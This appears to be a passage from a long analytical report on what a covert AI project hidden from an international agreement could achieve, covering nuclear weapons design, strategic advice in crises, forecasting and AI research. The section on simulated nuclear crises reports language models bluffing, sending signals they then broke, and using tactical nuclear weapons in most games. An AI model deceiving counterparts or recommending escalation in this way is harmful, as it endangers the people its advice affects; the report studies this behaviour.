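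| Nth Country Experiment, 1964–1967 | Three physicists, three person-years | A $60 million plant with several hundred staff (an estimate; nobody built it) |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because many of the people at the Pacific test were ships' crews and much of the work at Los Alamos was engineering. Still, the people who had the ideas were always a small fraction of the people needed to use them.

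France came closest to having everything it needed for a hydrogen bomb except the design idea. It tested an atomic bomb in February 1960 but did not test a hydrogen bomb until August 1968, eight and a half years later. China, with a much weaker industry, took only 32 months. French scientists later recalled that one of them, Michel Carayol, suggested the right approach in the spring of 1967 and that his superiors did not at first see its importance. That autumn a British official hinted that Carayol was right, and France tested the bomb within a year.

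A covert model might have given the French the idea sooner, but it would have had more trouble replacing the British hint. Carayol's colleagues already had the answer and could not tell that it was better than the alternatives, so a hundred more suggestions from a model would have made the choice harder. It's also unclear how much time an earlier answer would have saved, because the plant that supplied France's highly enriched uranium wasn't fully operational until 1967.

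### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi use the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge to explain why designs are so much easier to pass on than weapons. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives their definitions. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, has not been written down and perhaps cannot be. People learn it by practice or from someone who already has the skill.

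In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If the last experienced designers retired without training successors, the world would to some extent have uninvented the bomb. Anyone who wanted it back would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises the evidence. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join Los Alamos in the 1940s because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists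 were excellent and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked on the original.

Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, adds the case of Livermore, which the United States set up in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory. Livermore had access to everything that Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests failed, and one didn't knock over the tower that held the device. Dennis also cites news reports that China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough material for two bombs in 1982. This help seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme.

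If this is right, a hidden AI model would be at a disadvantage, because it learns mostly from text, which leaves out tacit knowledge. An American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, according to Dennis, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 such designers.

However, some of the evidence has other explanations. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country devastated by the war. This alone might account for most of the four years. Livermore's designers lacked experience, but they also took more risks, because they deliberately tried materials and methods very different from those at Los Alamos. They also learned fast, and the laboratory was developing the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile before the decade was over.

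The Nth Country Experiment also fits the theory poorly, since its three physicists had no practical experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a state willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. But Frank, who supervised the experiment, agreed with them about everything after the design. He told officials that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that most technical people thought it much harder to transfer real understanding.

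The boundary between the two kinds of knowledge also moves. Dennis gives the example of copying DNA in the laboratory, which at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands". Companies then built the skill into machines that any laboratory can now buy. AI may speed up this process in weapons work, for instance by learning from a factory's records of what went wrong or by helping a new engineer find a fault. But a model can learn from such records only if a factory already exists and has kept them.

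Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but doesn't stop it. This fits the record better than the idea of uninvention. The delay also gives rivals more time to notice. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, American intelligence followed South Africa's nuclear programme in reasonable detail, even though it was small and secret. A state can hide a model in one building, but the plants, workshops and tests needed to turn an idea into a weapon are much harder to hide. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and a model supplies at most part of one of these.

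### Frontier models at American weapons laboratories

American weapons laboratories already run frontier models secretly but legally, on machines of a size a covert project might have. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory agreed with OpenAI to install the company's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. In May an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held the model's parameters, according to Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

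By August 2025, OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers from all three American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) share the machine. The planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and finding safeguards against biological threats. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100. At ten copies per chip, it could run about 25,000 copies of a model.

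The most concrete result so far is Aires Tide, which is a test vehicle, not a weapon. It measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. The laboratories designed it using a commercial frontier model and two supercomputers, and 3D-printed some of its parts. Aerospace Testing International reports that researchers designed, built and tested it between October 2025 and March 2026. In May they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah.

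The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA 2026), which runs the laboratories, says the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than it would have been with traditional manufacturing. The comparison combines AI with 3D printing and extensive simulation, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model. The project also needed three national laboratories, a factory in Kansas City and a test range. One of the two supercomputers, Livermore's El Capitan, has more than 44,000 processors, about 17 times the number of AI chips in Venado.

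Another example from Livermore is closer to the Los Alamos argument about attempts that take few resources. Nuclear Engineering International describes an open-weight model that staff had trained further on documentation for one of the laboratory's simulation programs. A designer gave it a hand-drawn diagram of a target for fusion experiments and a request in plain English. The model set up the simulation, ran thousands of variations and arrived at a new design. This relied on a simulation program that the laboratory had spent years building and checking against experiments, but it didn't require a secret model or a frontier developer.

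The government plans to do much more. Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects in the Genesis Mission, a $5 billion programme to use AI in government science (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). In July 2026, NNSA announced that Los Alamos is also getting two new supercomputers.

Brandon Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, wants to use the programme to improve warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production. As head of the NNSA, he has good reason to promote it, but he writes that developing thermonuclear warheads still takes years and that he expects no simple fix. He sees the main benefit as being able to produce new kinds of weapon quickly when a threat appears. That depends on factories at least as much as on design, which is why the NNSA paired AI with 3D printing.

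### Which states lack only an idea

A state without nuclear material would gain very little from a hidden model. The National Security Archive judges that access to this material is still the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The plants that produce the material are large and slow to build, and inspectors and intelligence agencies already look for them.

The established nuclear powers have the material and the factories, and some also have data from past tests, which matters more for AI. Designers rely on simulation programs called codes. According to Dennis, 10% to 30% of American nuclear tests were used to check the codes' predictions, which is about 100 to 300 of the 1,054 tests the United States carried out. China carried out 45 tests in total. A state with a well-tested code can check thousands of AI-generated ideas using some computing time. Without such a code,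 it has to trust the model or carry out a nuclear test, which the whole world would detect.

But the states with the most data have the least need for a better warhead, because their existing warheads already deter their rivals. They also could not field one soon, since even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, as Generous and colleagues note. Secrecy also adds little to a deterrent, because a deterrent works only if the other side knows about it.

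An idea that defeated a rival's existing weapons would be far more valuable. Pruet and colleagues point out that three NATO countries and Russia rely on their missile submarines being hard to find. Researchers have long tried to use AI to pick out a submarine's faint signals from the noise of the sea. A state that already has underwater sensors might need only a better algorithm. It could test each candidate on old recordings of its own submarines, whose positions it knows, and then install the best one as a software update, without a factory or test site that others could detect. The rival could not respond quickly even if it found out. For example, the first of the new American Columbia-class submarines has been under construction since 2020 and is due in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century.

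That is close to the ideal case for a few hidden copies, but it may not exist. The recordings might contain no usable signal, and then no number of attempts would find one. If detection needed a new kind of sensor, the state would have to manufacture it and deploy it across an ocean, which would take years and be hard to conceal. The states most likely to benefit are therefore a few major military powers that already have the sensors, the recordings and the weapons to act on what they find. They could also turn to legal models more easily than other states could.

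## Strategic advice to leaders: evidence from simulated crises and forecasting

Any government can act on good strategic advice, often within hours, using the diplomats and forces it already has, whereas a better algorithm for finding submarines helps only a state with the right sensors. Advice also needs fewer running copies than any other use, because there is one leader to advise and usually one crisis at a time. The main difficulty is judging whether the advice is good.

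### A week of advice

Suppose ten copies of a model work around the clock for a week, each writing 20 tokens a second. Some draft options, some argue against them and others play the rival. Together they write

10 copies × 20 tokens per second × 604,800 seconds = 121 million tokens

This would cost about $1,800 at Kimi K3's list price, or $12,000 at the price of the AES search. Reading intelligence reports would cost extra, but models read much faster than they write. At ten copies per chip, the writing would occupy one chip, so even the smallest installation that can hold a large model has far more capacity than the advisers would use.

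President Kennedy's advisers spoke about 260,000 words in 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). That is about 350,000 tokens, which ten copies could write in half an hour. A leader who read 10,000 words of advice a day would see less than 0.1% of what the copies could write in a week, so extra copies are useful only if they improve the advice the leader reads.

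### Three models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources and a regime fighting for survival. Twelve games had a deadline.

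In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and did not have to match the signals, so a model could bluff. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was unintended.

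| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The models reasoned a great deal about deception and resolve. When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which made it look reliable. At higher levels of escalation, in 60% to 70% of cases it went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 got a reputation for restraint, and its opponents learned to exploit this. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but it still predicted a milder move and lost.

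At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of a simulated accident. Nuclear threats and strikes made the other side step back only a quarter of the time. The models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when they were losing.

The effect of deadlines may be the most important result for a leader choosing an adviser. A leader who had picked Claude for its perfect record in the open-ended games would have lost most of the deadline games. All six of GPT-5.2's wins came in the eight deadline games, which would happen only about 3% of the time if deadlines made no difference. Those games also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation.

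The games also had winners, and winning by nuclear strike counted as much as winning any other way, which may have encouraged the models to escalate. They may also have refused to concede partly because they were playing the leader. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a language model instead advised a company's vice president on where to invest. In 500 cases the vice president wanted to put more money into a division after bad results, and the model never agreed. A model might therefore be better at advising a leader to cut his losses than at doing so when it plays the leader, though company investment decisions are very different from decisions in a war.

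### Experts and models in the same game

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the American president on a confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The models played the same game separately. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9.

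The models tended to hold fire unless the other side shot first, but the two GPT-4 models were more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon pick targets. When the models simulated a discussion within a team, the members agreed with each other to an unrealistic degree. Describing the members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

Those models are very old. The newer models in Payne's tournament formed quite different views of each opponent and used those views to plan. But the tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether these models judge a crisis better than experts do. Lamparth and colleagues couldn't show this for the older models either, because they designed their game to have no best answer. A model that chose the same actions as the experts might share their mistakes.

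Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight newer models for recommendations in 151 scenarios, about half of them crises in which a state had to decide how far to escalate. In the crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. No model recommended using them in more than 1.9% of its answers.

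This looks like much less escalation than Payne found, but each of his games contained about 31 decisions. If every decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of a nuclear strike, 45% of games would include at least one. Pressure that builds over a game may explain much of the remaining difference.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. A leader who asks once may get a recommendation that the same model would contradict if asked again. A project with spare capacity could ask a hundred times and look at the spread, but a large majority for one answer would show only what the model tends to recommend. Jensen and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that any model is suited to nuclear decisions.

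### Forecasting against the best people

Forecasting is easier to score because the outcome eventually becomes known. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from political and economic experts, who turned out to be barely more accurate than chance. He later identified a small group of people who were much better, and called them superforecasters.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose models a little over 61. Answering 50% to every question scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100.

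The comparison is weaker than those decimals suggest. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts statistically for the difficulty of newer questions. It acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this adjustment gets less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although they do best in teams that discuss and revise. It also points out that an earlier model, GPT-4.5, largely copied the prediction-market prices it was shown, with a correlation of 0.994. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but these are fair objections.

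Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicted that the best AI systems would match top professionals in about six months, and they have nearly done so. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, the platform's seasonal open tournament, for the first time.

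Individual professionals still took the top four places in Wilson's ranking. His results also suggest that adding more forecasters does little to make up for lower quality. A team of all 274 AI forecasters lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, far more than the best ten did. The 274 varied widely in quality, so many copies of one strong model might perform differently.

Speed may be the bigger advantage for a leader in a crisis. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

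### What a better forecast is worth

The scores can be turned into a rough value. Suppose a leader can pay a cost C to prevent a loss L, for example by sending troops to deter an invasion. Paying makes sense if the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. A leader with a poor estimate of that probability will sometimes pay for nothing and sometimes fail to pay when it would have helped. If C is equally likely to be anything between zero and L, these mistakes cost an average of

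L × B ÷ 2

compared with perfect foresight. B is the forecaster's average squared error, the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The scores that Harford describes fit the formula 100 × (1 − √B), so B follows from the score.

| Forecaster | Score | B | Average cost of mistakes per $100 at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 | 0.250 | $12.50 |
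| Ordinary person | 62.8 | 0.138 | $6.92 |
| Best AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 | $4.87 |
| Superforecaster | 68.9 | 0.097 | $4.84 |
| Hypothetical hidden model | 75 | 0.063 | $3.13 |

Using the best AI system instead of an ordinary person's judgement saves about $2 for every $100 at stake, and a state could get that system legally. A hidden model that scored 75 would save another $1.74 per $100. On a decision with $100 billion at stake, the additional saving would average $1.7 billion, and the inference would cost a few thousand dollars.

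The calculation assumes that the leader knows C and L and that the measure works. In practice, a leader mostly needs to know what will happen if he orders a blockade and what will happen if he doesn't. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions in a test about a year ago. Experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

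Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the leader's question. Countries that impose blockades are often close to war already, so war can be more likely after a blockade without the blockade causing it. One remedy is to forecast every combination of the factors that might matter. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team. If a model used 100,000 tokens on each, 160 copies on 16 chips could work through them in about nine hours. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but knows of no study that shows how well it works.

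Human and AI forecasters have also done badly at predicting the progress of AI itself. This summer the best of both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem. A state that relied on such forecasts to judge its rivals' progress in AI could have made a serious mistake.

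### Why advice is hard to check

Strategic advice is harder to evaluate than codebreaking, where it is clear within hours whether an attack works. A leader who follows advice and avoids a war never finds out whether war would have come anyway. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) lists other obstacles to evaluation. Governments can invent moves that no test anticipated, rivals deliberately hide what they want, and leaders pursue several goals at once, including their own political survival. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers and other records and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI on this kind of work.

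The small number of crises makes it worse. Let c be the chance that advice changes a decision, w the chance that the change is for the better, and S the amount that the leader gains from a good change or loses from a bad one. The expected value of the advice is

c × (2w − 1) × S

If S is $100 billion and the advice changes one decision in ten, a model that is right 55% of the time is worth $1 billion per decision to the state, and one that is right 45% of the time costs it the same amount. A government would need to know the results of about 780 changed decisions to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a model that is right 55% of the time from one that is right half the time, and few leaders face more than a handful of major crises.

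A hidden project could try to make up for this with simulation. Payne's games took about 50,000 tokens each, so the ten copies could play about 2,400 in a week. The results would show how the model performs against itself or other models, which may differ greatly from how it would perform against a particular foreign leader. GPT-5.2, for example, interpreted Claude's broken signals as incompetence when they were part of a winning strategy.

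The Forecasting Research Institute is testing forecasts on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to measure that decision's effects. This could show whether a model understands cause and effect, but not whether it understands a rival government's cabinet.

### One decision against years of production

The outcome of a war sometimes depends on a single judgement. In January 1917 Germany's leaders decided to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning. The head of the naval staff had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons a month would force Britain to make peace within five months, before American help could matter. The submarines sank roughly that much at first, but Britain held out, and the United States entered the war in April. Probably no increase in German arms production would have made up for this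 mistake.

A model running on a few chips could have worked through the navy's figures in an afternoon, and its analysis might have shown that Britain could ration food and organise its ships into convoys. On this view, even a slight improvement in a leader's judgement is worth more than a new factory, and a state that could get that improvement secretly would be foolish not to.

But Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had already warned that the submarine campaign would bring the United States into the war. He gave way when the military commanders united against him. Germany's leaders had good advice and rejected it, a problem that a better adviser may not solve.

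It might be even harder to get people to consider a covert model's advice. The leader could not tell most of his colleagues where the advice came from, and they might have good reason to distrust it if he did. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and then revised their views less when they received new information. Secret advice to one person would also not get experts and decision-makers to think through the possibilities together, which Harford argues is the source of much of the value of forecasting and scenario planning.

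The opposite danger is that leaders trust a model too much. Models, like human experts, are good at making any conclusion sound well founded. An adviser that guessed at random would answer three yes-or-no questions in a row correctly one time in eight, and a leader might then follow its advice on a fourth, far more important decision.

### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

Advice can also fail because the adviser lacks a crucial fact. In October 1962 American officials greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and didn't know that those troops already had warheads for short-range nuclear weapons. An adviser could have reasoned carefully from the available evidence and recommended an invasion that started a nuclear war. More inference compute would not have revealed the warheads, but a spy or a broken cipher might have. This is an argument for a state with few hidden chips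 to use them on codebreaking first.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) calls the use of models to summarise documents and predict an adversary's moves promising, but argues that interpreting the adversary's intentions also requires human insight and empathy. Payne's tournament partly supports this. The models often described their opponents accurately but failed to foresee the decisive move, much as human leaders have.

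Still, intelligence is only useful to someone who interprets it well. A good adviser could have pointed out that the invasion plan depended on Cuba having no such warheads, and asked how sure anyone was. This takes reasoning more than secret information, and a few copies could do it for every major assumption in a plan. Reading everything that a large intelligence agency collects would take many more chips.

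### When the rival has a good adviser too

The evidence is mixed on whether a rival with an equally strong legal model would get the same advice, which would remove the advantage. Jensen and colleagues compared the eight models in pairs and found significant differences in their advice on escalation in 27 of the 28 pairs. Even two governments using the same model could get different recommendations, since its answers are often inconsistent.

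Another disadvantage of using a well-known model is that rivals can study it. Pozniak and Sania warn that a government's counterparts can exploit weaknesses in the model it relies on. A rival with access to the same model could run the crisis through it thousands of times and learn which threats tend to lead it to recommend backing down. The rival could not do this with a model it did not know existed, so secrecy has some value. The leader would also have to avoid following the model so closely that the rival could infer the model's tendencies from his decisions.

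The value of a private advantage depends on the kind of crisis. In a negotiation over a fixed piece of territory, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a better adviser helps only as long as the rival's is worse. In a crisis that neither side wants to turn into a war, each side benefits if the other's leader also gets good advice, so a government might prefer its rival to have a good model too.

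For now, there is much stronger evidence that legally permitted AI can provide fast, cheap forecasts than that a hidden model can provide decisive advice. A state that had already hidden chips to break codes would lose little by also asking the model about its diplomacy, if it treated the answers as one opinion among several. But if a state broke an agreement only to get this advice, it would risk getting caught for a benefit it had no good way to measure.

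## AI research: whether a few copies could find the next method

A better way to build AI may be the most valuable idea a hidden project could have, because it would let the project run more copies. If a new method let a model do the same work with a tenth of the computation, 10,000 hidden chips could do what used to take 100,000. The gain would be easier to measure than the value of political advice, and the project could use the method without a factory or a clinical trial.

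Large gains are normal in AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Finding such a method takes inference compute to think of ideas and write the code, and experiment compute to test them. A few copies are enough only if they can succeed with few experiments.

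### Thinking is the cheaper part

OpenAI has published the best figures on how much AI its own researchers use. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. By October the median had risen to $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which cites a follow-up OpenAI published in November.

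For that money, the agents completed without human help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the improvement may come from people choosing tasks better.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved complex code for running models. A hidden project would need that kind of code to get the most out of its chips.

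At $3 per chip-hour, the rate used above for the attacks on HAWK and AES, $2,400 pays for 800 chip-hours, or 33 chips running all day. The true number of chips is probably much lower. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about two agents running nonstop. Two agents would need a fifth of a chip at ten copies per chip, or four or five chips at the slowest speed measured for open models.

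Experiments take far more computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development computing on experiments and only 10% on the final training of its products. Epoch AI's figures imply that roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents were available for research and training at the end of 2025, excluding the chips that served customers. If 2,000 people shared 90% of that, each had the equivalent of about 540 H100s for experiments. The number of people is a guess, and doubling it would halve each person's share.

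| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | Researchers it could supply with agents at OpenAI's median rate | Researchers it could supply with agents and experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 17 |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 170 |
| 500,000 | 15,000 | 870 |

Ten thousand chips could therefore give a good-sized laboratory as much AI help as OpenAI's researchers get, but could run experiments at OpenAI's rate for only 17 people. The gap between AI help and experiments is probably even wider, because 33 chips is an upper limit for the agents.

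Some of those people would also need to be very good. Agents did little high-level planning at OpenAI through August. In the first half of the year, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement.

This may not last. The same researchers said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. IFP, an American think tank, describes a test in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%.

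### The case that chips set the pace

In its scenario, the AI Futures Project expects a secret Chinese effort to progress very slowly. In the branch where the hidden project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, it reaches superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) in about 2044, some 14 years after the agreement takes full effect. In the branch where the two countries race, superintelligence arrives in 2031.

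A reader asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years to do what looks like one year's work. One of the scenario's authors replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the project would have far less of it. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research, and the hidden project would have one two-hundredth as much.

These figures imply that the pace of research is roughly proportional to the square root of the computing, since one year's work takes 14 years with a two-hundredth of the computing, and the square root of 200 is about 14. By that rule, a project with 10,000 chips would be seven times slower again and would take about a century. The rule is crude because no single developer in the race would have all 100 million chips, and a racing developer's stock would grow while a hidden one's stayed the same. But progress in the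 scenario isn't simply proportional to chips, since the work would then take 200 years instead of 14.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which looks for the sources of past gains. An earlier estimate was that algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computing the model then needed to do equally well. Most changes saved less than half the computing. After adding everything they could find in other studies, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold for small models.

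Most of the missing gain appeared only in larger models. The biggest single change was the move from the LSTM, the standard design for language models until about 2017, to the transformer, which nearly all current models use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach higher accuracy. They estimated the gap at about 77 times for models the size of the largest in 2017, and larger still for those the size of the largest in 2023.

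The other change was in how developers split a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published rules that put too much of it into model size, and DeepMind corrected them in 2022. The error made little difference for small models and more for large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the better split a factor of 3.7. Because such factors multiply, their shares have to be compared as logarithms:

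log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) = 88%

Cunningham and colleagues convert this work into yearly gains of about 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over ten years, these compound to about 58-fold and 9,500-fold.

A project with few chips could therefore find an excellent method and get little from it. It might also fail to recognise the method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that older designs, including the LSTM, can be more efficient than the transformer at small scale.

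These results support only limited conclusions. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than today's, so any estimate for larger models is an extrapolation. The 3,360-fold gain also accounts for only part of the original 22,000, and the work covers only the period up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

Past methods also did not need very large scale by current standards. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would match all the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2023, so it could test a method on models as big as the biggest in this record. With 1,000 chips, each such test would take a hundred times as long.

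### The case for small experiments

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the decisive step toward human-level AI will not need many chips. In 2025 he argued that the bottleneck is the work of "researchers playing with toy models", who then publish what they find. He expects this work to produce a new kind of AI. Once people know how to build it, he thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

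If he is right, the square-root rule is irrelevant, because it describes how fast developers improve the kind of AI they have now. The human brain learns from far less text than a language model and runs on about 20 watts, which gives his view some support by showing that much more efficient learning is at least possible.

The history of the transformer gives evidence for both sides. It is the closest thing to a new kind of AI in the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and it depended on scale more than any other change did, which suggests that the next one may too. But even in their small models the transformer was well ahead, and its lead grew as the required accuracy rose. A careful team with a few dozen chips could have seen this and guessed that the lead would keep growing at larger scales.

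In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, and that more research could plausibly improve the methods. They also warn that small experiments may become less informative about what works as the largest models grow. The 2020 rules for splitting computing power were wrong partly because they were based on models that were too small.

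A model that chose experiments well could save chips in AI research, just as it could save months in a biology laboratory. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. If one idea in fifty works and a model can cut the list to ten without dropping that idea, the project needs a fifth as many experiments.

If Byrnes is right that toy models are enough, then every university has the equipment, and a covert project is one group among thousands. It would have an edge only if its secret model were much better at research than the legal models available to everyone else. Even then, the history of independent discoveries in cryptography suggests that it could not count on keeping the method to itself for long.

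### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Economists have tried to measure how well extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments, using a number called the elasticity of substitution (σ). If σ is well above 1, researchers can replace experiments with thinking quite easily. If it is below 1, whichever of the two is scarcer limits progress. If it is zero, extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

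A common formula for research effort, with thinking T and experiments E given equal weight, is

effort = (½ T^a + ½ E^a)^(1/a), where a = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Two versions of its model gave 2.58 and −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but −0.10 is close enough to zero to count as zero. The table uses the formula with σ at 2.58 and at 0.1, and an effort of 1 is the project's starting level.

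| Change in the project | Effort if σ = 2.58 | Effort if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the thinking, same experiments | 35 | 1.1 |
| Same thinking, one hundredth of the experiments | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 100 times the thinking, one hundredth of the experiments | 32 | 0.01 |

If the higher value is correct, a hidden project could lose 99% of its experiments and still keep a third of its research effort. Enough copies would then more than make up for the loss, but no number of copies would help if the lower value is correct.

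The two estimates differ because Whitfill and Wu counted experiments in two ways. For the estimate of 2.58, they used the amount of computing as the measure. Over the decade, chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies responded by using far more computing per employee, as one would expect if computing and researchers were easy to substitute for each other.

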